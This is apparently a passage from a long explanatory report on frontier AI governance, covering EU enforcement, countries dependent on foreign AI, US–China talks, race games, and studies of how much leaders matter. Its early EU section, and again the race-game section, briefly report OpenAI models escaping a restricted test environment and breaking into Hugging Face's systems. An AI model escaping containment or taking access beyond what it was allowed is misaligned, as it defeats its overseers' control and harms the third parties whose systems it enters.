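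The second route looks more promising. If Europe requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has no reason to do a less careful assessment for Americans. The AI Office can also demand safety information that US federal officials mostly have to request. But companies can limit some changes to Europe, such as labels on AI-generated images. They can also release a product there late or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could interpret images, saying that regulators there were unpredictable.

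The Act also has a serious gap in how it covers models before their release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that enforcement was uncertain in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before release. A regulator that mainly supervises products on sale may have little authority over what happens inside a company before release.

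Staffing also limits the AI Office. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. That may be enough to question a few frontier companies closely, but probably not to check everything they say.

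Penalties carry a political risk too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Taking a leading American model off the European market would also hurt the European businesses that use it, and Europe has no equally good replacement. The Commission's threat to fine a company is therefore more credible than a threat to ban its best model.

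Europe can set rules for foreign companies as long as they would rather comply than leave its market. It can probably make them document and test their models, but it is much less likely to decide what they build.

### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Countries without a large market or a frontier company have fewer options. The June order that disabled Fable 5 showed how little warning they might get. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that customers who reached the model through different cloud platforms all lost it at once, so using several cloud suppliers didn't help. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

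A government that can cut off access to a model can also restore it for only some customers. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, while other foreign customers still had to wait. Washington could also offer a country access to a model if it agrees to limit its work with Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has already accepted such limits in an agreement with the United States on AI data centres.

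Many governments have responded with national AI programmes, but these rarely make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The UAE has invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 but still relies on American chips. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre alone has about 550,000.

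Catching up would be extremely expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and on current trends a single frontier training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. About every eight months, better methods halve the computation needed to match an older model. A determined country could therefore build something like last year's model, but it would still be behind when it finished.

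Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest goals:

| What a country could secure | Approximate cost | What it would protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers, running open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign service |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Developers ignoring a small market |
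| Experts who can test and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Having to trust the developer's claims |

This would work well for routine tasks, such as writing discharge summaries in England's hospitals. The country would still need foreign chips eventually, but the ones it already had would keep working.

Cyber defence is harder, because an older model may miss flaws that an attacker's newer one finds. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with closed American models. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times.

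Open-weight models also create a new dependency, usually on China. Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, and in July the United States was reportedly considering restricting access to Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with those models, were lobbying in Washington about them at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights instead of relying on a website for them.

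American developers also depend on other countries, where they earn a growing share of their revenue. This gives them a good reason to oppose another shutdown, although it couldn't prevent the one in June. Europe began building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS, even though the two were allies. Another order like June's might persuade more countries to pay for alternatives to American AI, but frontier models go out of date much faster than satellites and would need replacing more often.

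### Who are "we"?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) that countries can still make meaningful choices about AI together. He offers ways to judge and improve the many overlapping treaties, standards and institutions that already exist, rather than proposing a single world regulator.

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Maas's book, Chesterman (2026) objects to the word "we", which Maas uses more than 400 times, often when saying what "we" should do about AI. Chesterman replies that the people who could do it are divided between governments and companies, which have different kinds of power and may not want the same thing. Humanity's need for global rules does not give OpenAI or the Chinese government a reason to accept them.

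Chesterman's best example is the Global Digital Compact, which members of the United Nations (UN) adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws comply with international law, including human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body whose recommendations fed into the compact.

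The objection is good, but a book about cooperation has to address somebody, and Maas is right that governments could achieve things together that none could achieve alone. Chesterman may also underestimate governments when he says companies decide when to release frontier models, since in China a company has to register a public chatbot before releasing it.

"We" also leaves out most countries. The UN found in 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven main international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) complains that governments of the Global South had no part in the White House accord, although its terms affect models their citizens use. He adds that companies asked the UN Security Council for rules in September while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were privately planning their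 own standards body.

### What international talks have produced

The UN has produced new forums but no binding rules for frontier AI. The 2024 compact led to a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel, which first met in July 2026. The panel can give smaller countries expert advice that doesn't come from a developer, but it can't inspect a company or stop a model. A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 but hasn't agreed on a treaty. Chesterman notes that the countries most able to use such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits.

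A separate initiative by Finland and Norway proposes an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, but the Trump administration opposes international regulation.

Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China would currently accept an enforceable agreement on AI. The United States can regulate its companies without one, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential weights and training methods. An agreement about how governments use AI may be easier to reach, because it doesn't require inspecting companies. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

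Talks between the United States and China have picked up since Chatham House described them as at a standstill. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

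For now, therefore, the last word on a frontier model depends mainly on national law, or in Europe on EU law:

| Decision | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | The company | The company, though the state influences its access to chips and money | The company, which must notify the Commission about the most advanced models |
| How the model behaves | The company | The company, within the party's limits on content | The company, which must assess and reduce serious risks |
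| When to release it | The company; early government access is voluntary | The CAC for public chatbots; usually the company for open weights | The company |
| Whether to withdraw it | The company or the federal government | The company or the party-state | The company or, within the EU, the Commission |

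## What is the argument that social systems matter more than individuals?

The *systems view* is that competition, money and rules push whoever runs an AI company or a government towards much the same decisions, so replacing that person changes little. The *individual view* is that outcomes can depend substantially on who holds a powerful post.

The systems view is strongest when its parts support each other. Suppose an AI company needs a new chief executive. The board will pick someone who suits the job as it is. If it picks an unusual person by mistake, the job's incentives will leave her little room to act unusually. If she does so anyway, the board will dismiss her or a competitor will overtake the company. Even if every company had a cautious chief executive, competition could still lead to a result that none of them wanted.

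### Four claims, and how each could be wrong

Leadership posts go to people who fit them. A frontier company needs billions of dollars from investors, and someone who thinks larger models are a mistake won't ask for that money or get it. Some people rule themselves out even earlier by deciding not to work on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

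If this claim is right, the heads of rival companies should share the beliefs that got them their jobs, and successors should resemble the people they replace. The claim would be wrong if boards regularly appointed opponents of the company's strategy and kept them. It also partly supports the view that individuals matter, because selection is only necessary if different people would do the job differently.

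Incentives limit what a leader can do. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost roughly $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. A chief executive who holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing keeps paying for chips while customers try a competitor's product. She can still order the delay, but most people in her position will settle for a shorter one.

To refute this claim, we would need leaders in nearly identical positions who made very different decisions and survived. The Pentagon dispute comes close, since other AI developers accepted "any lawful use" while Anthropic refused and remained one of the largest companies in the industry. Laboratory games give weaker evidence. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares human players with AI models in a simulated race between two companies, where a company can lose everything by making unsafe choices. The humans'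 play varied more than the models', although all players faced the same payoffs.

Boards replace leaders who refuse to compete, or rivals overtake them. The Pentagon dispute supports this claim because the Pentagon could buy from somebody else if Anthropic refused, although Anthropic's ability to refuse counts against the claim about narrow incentives. Because open-weight models are so close behind, a developer that withholds a capability probably delays it by only months. The claim would be refuted if a capability stayed unavailable for many years because one company declined to build it, even though others had the money and knowledge to do so.

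Some of the most important outcomes are ones that nobody intends. If AI companies keep cutting a week from their safety testing because their competitors did, testing can shrink to almost nothing even though no executive wanted that. Evidence that someone foresaw the result, preferred it and could have prevented it would refute this explanation in a particular case.

The argument depends mostly on whether leaders are replaceable. A leader can be unusual and free to act but still make little difference if somebody else would have done the same thing three months later.

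### Great men and their substitutes

This argument dates from the nineteenth century, though its examples are new. In lectures in 1840, the Scottish writer Thomas Carlyle described world history as "the biography of great men". The English philosopher Herbert Spencer replied in *The Study of Sociology* (1873) that a society has to produce a great man before he can change it. Newton would not have discovered the laws of motion if he had been born among people without mathematics.

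Spencer's reply doesn't show that a society that produced one Newton had someone else who could have taken his place. Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist, tried to address this problem in an 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. He accepted that a leader's character can change particular events, but thought that economic forces set the general trend. He argued that if Napoleon had died in battle in the 1790s, another general would have taken power, because France's new property owners wanted order. That general might have fought fewer wars, but Plekhanov thought French society would have ended up much the same.

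Plekhanov also thought that an optical illusion makes us overrate leaders. Once Napoleon had become France's strongman, he kept every other general out of that role, so nobody saw what they could have done in it. We may overrate AI executives for the same reason, but we also can't check that other people would have behaved the same way in their jobs. Economists have tried to get round this problem by studying what happens after leaders die unexpectedly.

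### Structural risk

In AI policy, the systems view often appears as *structural risk*. People had usually sorted harms from AI into misuse, where someone uses it maliciously, and accidents, where it behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also ask how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

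One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which on one disputed account helped turn a crisis into a war. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

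Their other main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

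The crash only partly supports the systems view. Competition put pressure on the engineers, but so did the decision one executive might make, and he could have told them that nobody would lose a job because the car was cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe rightly limit their claim, saying that in *many* situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one person or company behaved differently.

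Structural pressure is harder to relieve between countries because they have no common government. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. An adversary could say the same about the United States, and then both might build weapons that neither wanted.

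### Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave this kind of trap its popular name, Moloch, in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In the Bible, Moloch is the god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, lists the essay's fourteen scenarios, which include fishermen who fail to install filters that would benefit them all.

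Suppose 100 fish farms share a lake. Each farm without a filter dirties the water enough to cost every farm $10 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. Each farm loses $1,000 a month if nobody has a filter, but only $300 if everyone does. But a farmer who installs a filter alone spends $300 to save himself $10, so nobody installs one.

Alexander argued more broadly that in a fierce enough competition, people who give up something valuable to get ahead will displace those who won't. Eventually everyone has given it up, and nobody is further ahead than before. The farmers' kindness hardly matters, because a kind farmer who uses a filter goes out of business first.

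Putting one ruler above all the competitors would not solve the problem, because a dictator has to keep his generals and officials loyal, and some of them want his job. He also has foreign rivals, and so would a president who took charge of AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system seizes power and no person plans it.

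The argument starts from why economies and governments serve people at all. People vote and choose what to buy, but economies and governments also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason not to antagonise too many of its own people.

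If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. A company that kept people in charge of its purchasing might lose to one that let AI do it faster. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would need its citizens less, much as some oil-rich governments do now. Its police might use AI to stop protests before they began. Kulveit and colleagues extend the claim about replacement to everyone, writing that people who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

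According to this argument, one part of society is unlikely to rescue the others. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then afford food and housing, but they would depend on the government for both, while the government would no longer depend on them.

Norway weakens the oil comparison. It has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Institutions can evidently outlast the needs that helped create them, though perhaps not forever. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to strikes, new laws or a change of government that slows the technology down.

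Displacement also requires strong competition. A company with few rivals can keep some people in charge and still survive, and so can a country whose neighbours don't threaten it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that good leaders of individual companies could not remove alone, but they haven't shown that competition will always be strong enough to cause it.

### Does it matter who runs OpenAI?

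In 2026, a *New Yorker* profile of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman opened with the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than people. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* replied that the industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it, so Altman's rise or fall isn't the story that matters.

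This argument is convincing about OpenAI's general direction, because any chief executive would have to keep more than a million chips busy and persuade investors to pay for more. It is less convincing about decisions that investors don't force, such as what to tell the public after an accident or whether to sell to the military. Someone who worries about Altman's power is presumably thinking of a single decision in an emergency, when a board or a competitor might not have time to correct it.

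### A game in which racing always pays

The argument is easier to test with a small game in which two companies, A and B, each choose to pause development or race. The points show how good each result is for each company.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so racing *dominates*, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

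Many people in the industry think they are playing this game. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system to slow development, saying that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any one company from slowing down alone. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidently a company can pause alone for a short time, even if it can't do so for long.

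Now suppose company A has a leader who cares about safety and values pausing at 1.5 extra points, whatever B does. When B pauses, pausing is worth 4.5 to her and racing is worth 4. When B races, pausing is worth 1.5 and racing is worth 1. She therefore pauses either way, as would anyone who valued pausing at more than 1 extra point. Her values change what her own company does, but B's payoffs are the same as before, so B still races and gets 4.

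Suppose instead that a government fines each company 2 points for racing. A company now gets 2 points if it races alone and −1 if both race, so both companies pause, even if their leaders care only about profit. Any fine above 1 point has this effect if racers always pay it. If officials catch only half of them, the fine has to be above 2 points.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that things would be much better if they were only 95% selfish. In this game, 5% concern for the rival company would not change the outcome, because a leader pauses only if she gives the rival's points at least a third of the weight of her own. But AI companies can also harm people outside the industry. If racing did more than 20 points of harm to the rest of the world, two leaders who gave other people's losses 5% of the weight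 of their own would both pause, even without a fine.

### A game in which trust decides

With two numbers changed, each company now gets 4 points if both pause, and a company that races alone gets 3. A company that pauses alone still gets 0, and each still gets 1 if both race.

A now wants to do whatever B does. If B pauses, pausing is better by 4 to 3, and if B races, racing is better by 1 to 0. Let *q* be the probability that A's leader assigns to B pausing. On average, pausing is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half.

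Under the same incentives, both companies could pause for years without the threat of a fine, or both could race although neither wants to. The outcome depends on whether each leader trusts the other, so a leader with a record of broken promises could start a race that a more reliable person in the same post would have avoided.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma of this kind. Their payoffs favour cooperation much more strongly: 10 each for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They suggest that one state could promise to hold back if the other does too, which would help if the promise were believable.

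*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a review of experiments on such dilemmas by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded that people cooperate more when they understand the situation and have reason to believe that others will cooperate too. AI companies can give each other such reasons by, for example, letting outsiders inspect their work.

The same work mentions the game of Chicken, in which joint racing is the worst result for both companies. If we change the original table so that each company gets −5 when both race, each would prefer to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. A leader who seems reckless may frighten a rival into pausing, so character matters here too, though in an undesirable way.

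### How fear of disaster changes the game

Leaders may also disagree about which game they are in. In the original table, racing is the better choice whatever the other company does. That can change if racing by either company might cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone is worth 90% of 4, or 3.6 points, which still beats the 3 points from joint pausing. Above 25%, racing alone is worth less than 3 points, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. At 40%, each company should pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pause.

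Now suppose A's leader estimates the risk at 40% and B's leader at 10%. B will race whatever A does. A's leader would pause if B did too, but she knows B will race, so she races as well, since 0.6 points is better than nothing. Both companies race because one person, B's leader, thinks the risk is only 10%. A new leader of B who also put the risk at 40% could make a joint pause possible, even with no change in laws or markets.

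### What the formal models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level, with lower safety making it faster. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

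If no team knows its own or anyone else's skill, the equilibrium risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity, *e*, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding competitors is enough to make the result worse, even when no team is more careless or wicked than the others.

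Halving enmity cuts the two teams' risk from 50% to zero. Markets and national rivalry cause some enmity, but so do personal grudges, which a leader can sometimes end. Individuals can therefore matter even in a model in which every team is alike.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster is possible only when the leading company's AI models are ahead of safety research. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing company. If both companies kept pace with safety research instead, their profits would grow by 10% a year without any risk of disaster. Both would then be better off keeping that pace than racing once the average risk from racing passed about 10% a year.

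Each company might still be tempted to go ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that both companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, pacing can be an equilibrium and racing cannot. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. The companies in their model consider only their own lost profits, and a company that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to pace.

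The danger depends on the leading company, so a pause by the company in second place does not directly reduce it. A cautious leader therefore matters more if her company is in first place, unless the company behind soon overtakes it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two countries instead. Both may pause, both may race, or they may face a trust game, depending on how far ahead one is, how much the winner gains and how bad they think losing control of AI would be. In another case, the country in front pauses while the one behind races to catch up, much like the cautious leader whose rival kept racing. The researchers argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but anyone can check how the results change with different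 numbers.

The models seem to differ on the effects of secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 1, the risk is 50% when nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% when everyone does, because teams that find they are close in skill cut more corners. A later model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also includes an opposite effect, because teams that discover they are far apart may compete less. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder.

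Timing explains much of the difference. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, but the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch each other and respond. Suppose the two companies in the original table play repeatedly, each pausing until the other races and then racing for ever. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. If a company can hide its racing for three rounds, that chance has to be at least 69%. Inspections could therefore make a pause possible between companies that don't trust each other.

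How much a leader matters thus depends on the game. If racing is each company's best choice whatever its rival does, replacing one leader won't stop the rival, and a penalty for racing works better than an appeal to conscience. If each company does best by holding back when it expects the others to, the leaders' beliefs and reputations can determine whether the companies race. Real AI companies may move between these games as their models become more dangerous, or as executives change their minds about the danger.

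### Is the systems view fatalistic?

Even if social systems matter more than individuals, people can change those systems, because they make the rules that companies compete under. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames much of the danger on competition between largely unregulated companies, but insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. Countries agreed to both even though some of them were rivals.

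The harder objection is that the politicians who must pass the law or sign the treaty have incentives too. A senator whose donors oppose a penalty on racing may vote against it. This makes reform difficult but not impossible, since voters and events can also change a senator's incentives. Fatalism can even make a race more likely. In the trust game, a leader who thinks racing is inevitable will race, which gives her rival good reason to race too.

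Companies can also try to change what they compete on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which companies would have to match each other's safety work to win customers. He now thinks this isn't enough and that the industry must slow down. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei wrote this, and doubts that companies should be allowed to regulate themselves.

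### Does it excuse the people in charge?

Executives have an interest in blaming competition. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says calling a risk "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He contrasts this with "accident", which people use for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes while still blaming Boeing.

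Explaining why someone acted doesn't settle whether they should have. A company that would go bankrupt by pausing has a better excuse than one that would lose a month's growth. How the leader got into that position also matters, because nobody forced today's executives to start or join an AI company.

Pressure from rivals doesn't excuse a company for helping to keep the race going. In the original game, A and B would each gain 2 points from a penalty that made both pause. A company that races because its rivals do can still support such a penalty, and if it lobbies against one that would apply equally to its rivals, it can't blame them for the lobbying. Lobbying also leaves more of a public record than an executive's private reasons for racing, so outsiders have a better chance of checking it.

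## Do leaders change what happens to countries and companies?

National leaders can change how fast their country's economy grows, and the evidence is strongest for autocrats with few checks on their power. Chief executives clearly differ in how they run companies, but researchers disagree about how much the choice of chief executive affects profits.

Both findings bear on the systems view, which predicts that replacing one leader with another won't change much.

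### Why a leader's effect is hard to measure

Suppose a country's economy grows by 5% a year under one president and 1% under the next. The first president may have been better, or just luckier. Growth also helps leaders keep their jobs, because during booms voters tend to re-elect governments and coups are rarer. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimate that when growth is one percentage point lower, the probability that the country changes leader that year is half a percentage point higher. Long-serving leaders would therefore have slightly better records on average even if leaders had no effect on growth.

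Companies have the same problem. If a board dismisses its chief executive during a recession and profits then recover with the economy, the new chief executive will probably get the credit.

The ideal way to test whether leaders matter would be to replace them at random times and see what happened. Nobody can do that, but some leaders die in office at times unrelated to the economy.

### Deaths in office

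Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a failing economy might motivate an assassin. The other 77 died of illness, most often heart disease, or in accidents, such as Harold Holt of Australia, who drowned while skin-diving. They had enough data to study economic growth around 57 of these deaths.

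"Do Leaders Matter?" compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. It tested whether the changes in either direction were larger than the country's usual ups and downs. It didn't test for an average rise or fall, because growth should fall after a good leader dies and rise after a bad one dies. The average change was almost exactly zero, but the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal.

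The size of the leaders' effect follows from that figure. If each leader's quality is unrelated to the previous leader's, the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth is *σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*). Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a country's annual growth (about 6 percentage points in these countries), *J* is the variance of the changes divided by its normal value (1.31), and *T* is the number of years in each period (five). The result is about 1.5 percentage points a year. A country that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is 16% richer after a decade.

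| Leaders who died | Number | Extra variance in growth changes | Effect of a one-standard-deviation better leader | Probability of a result this strong if leaders had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 31% | 1.5 points a year | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 62% | 2.1 points a year | 2% |
| Democrats | 22 | None | None detected | 46% |

Six of the leaders are in neither group. The effect was especially clear for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken detected no effect for the 15 autocrats whose countries had parties.

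In one of the most dramatic cases, China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, growth averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and 2.4% after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Many other leaders' deaths made no visible difference to growth.

Jones and Olken's tests supported the design. When they pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in growth around the false dates. Recent growth also didn't predict when leaders would die.

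The result for democracies is less secure than the table suggests, partly because it depends on only 22 deaths. A second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves, puts the probability in the last column at 4% for autocrats and 11% for democrats, which is not a very large contrast. (The contrast is much larger if the comparison skips the first year after the death.)

The method would also miss leaders' influence if each successor closely resembled the person who died. When a prime minister dies, the governing party usually picks a colleague with similar views. So growth might stay the same because incentives and constraints limit democratic leaders' power, or because parties keep selecting similar people.

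### Assassins who missed

In November 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Whether an assassination attempt succeeds often depends on luck, even though the decision to attempt it is not random.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) used the luck involved in whether an assassination attempt succeeds to study the effects of killing a leader. It covered nearly 300 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, about 60 of which killed their target. A country whose autocrat was killed was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than one whose autocrat survived, and the change tended to last. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

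Some of the gap may come from the failed attempts, because a dictator who survives a bomb may arrest the opposition. Even so, a few minutes or inches determined whether some leaders survived, and that changed how their countries were governed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that institutions are the cause and leaders the effect.

### Which leaders deserve credit for growth?

Leaders matter in general, but it is hard to tell which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950. Like Jones and Olken, they found that leaders' effects varied substantially, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points of growth a year. But a country's growth also fluctuates from year to year by about 4.6 points for other reasons. Over six years, roughly the average time in office, these fluctuations would typically move average growth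 by about 1.9 points, more than the typical difference between leaders.

Easterly and Pennings had complete data for 646 leaders who served at least three years, and could confidently distinguish the leader's effect on economic growth from zero for only 44, or about 7%. The best was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, isn't among the 44, partly because China's growth was volatile and partly because it was also high under most of China's other leaders. In simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced larger errors than assuming all leaders were equally good.

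This doesn't contradict the study of deaths. A casino that throws each of its dice six times can learn from the thousands of combined throws that some dice are loaded, but still not know which ones.

Easterly and Pennings cast doubt on the sharp contrast between autocracies and democracies. They estimate that the standard deviation of leaders' effects is 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition and 1.04 points in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Democratic leaders were 27% of the sample but 36% of those with a clear effect (16 of 44), because growth is steadier in democracies, which makes a leader's influence easier to see. Democratic leaders therefore probably do affect growth, and the sample of 22 deaths was too small to detect it.

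The same estimates do not settle whether individuals or systems matter more. Lasting differences between countries, which would include their institutions, had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, half that of leaders. But Easterly and Pennings had already removed differences between regions, some of which probably come from institutions. They also credited the head of government with anything a finance minister or central banker did, and they describe their model as intentionally favourable to leaders.

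### Do autocrats help growth?

Even if autocrats have more influence than democratic leaders, they don't seem better placed to deliver growth. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) tested this idea in 133 countries, with data from as early as 1858. If leaders' effects were pure chance, about 2.5% of autocrats should appear significantly good for growth and 2.5% significantly bad. The paper found that 3.3% appeared good, which is close enough to be chance, and 6.8% appeared bad, which is more than chance would explain.

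Rizio and Skali compare each autocrat's record with average growth across all countries and years. So if a country grows slowly because it is landlocked or at war, several of its autocrats would look bad whatever they did. This may explain some of the excess of bad autocrats.

They also compared growth before and after these leaders took office. Growth fell significantly under the bad autocrats but did not rise under the good ones. The finding about good autocrats is more convincing. Rizio and Skali picked both groups by their records in office, so we would expect some fall under the bad ones and some rise under the good ones from luck alone. Since growth did not rise even under the good autocrats, they probably inherited their success.

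An autocrat's freedom to act thus seems to increase the harm done by the worst leaders more than the good done by the best. This weakens the case for giving one person control of anything important in the hope that he will be a good leader.

### Bosses who change companies

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 senior American managers who had worked at two or more large companies between 1969 and 1999, to separate each manager's influence from the company's. If a company buys more of its competitors after a new boss arrives, and her previous company also did so while she worked there, that suggests she brought the habit with her.

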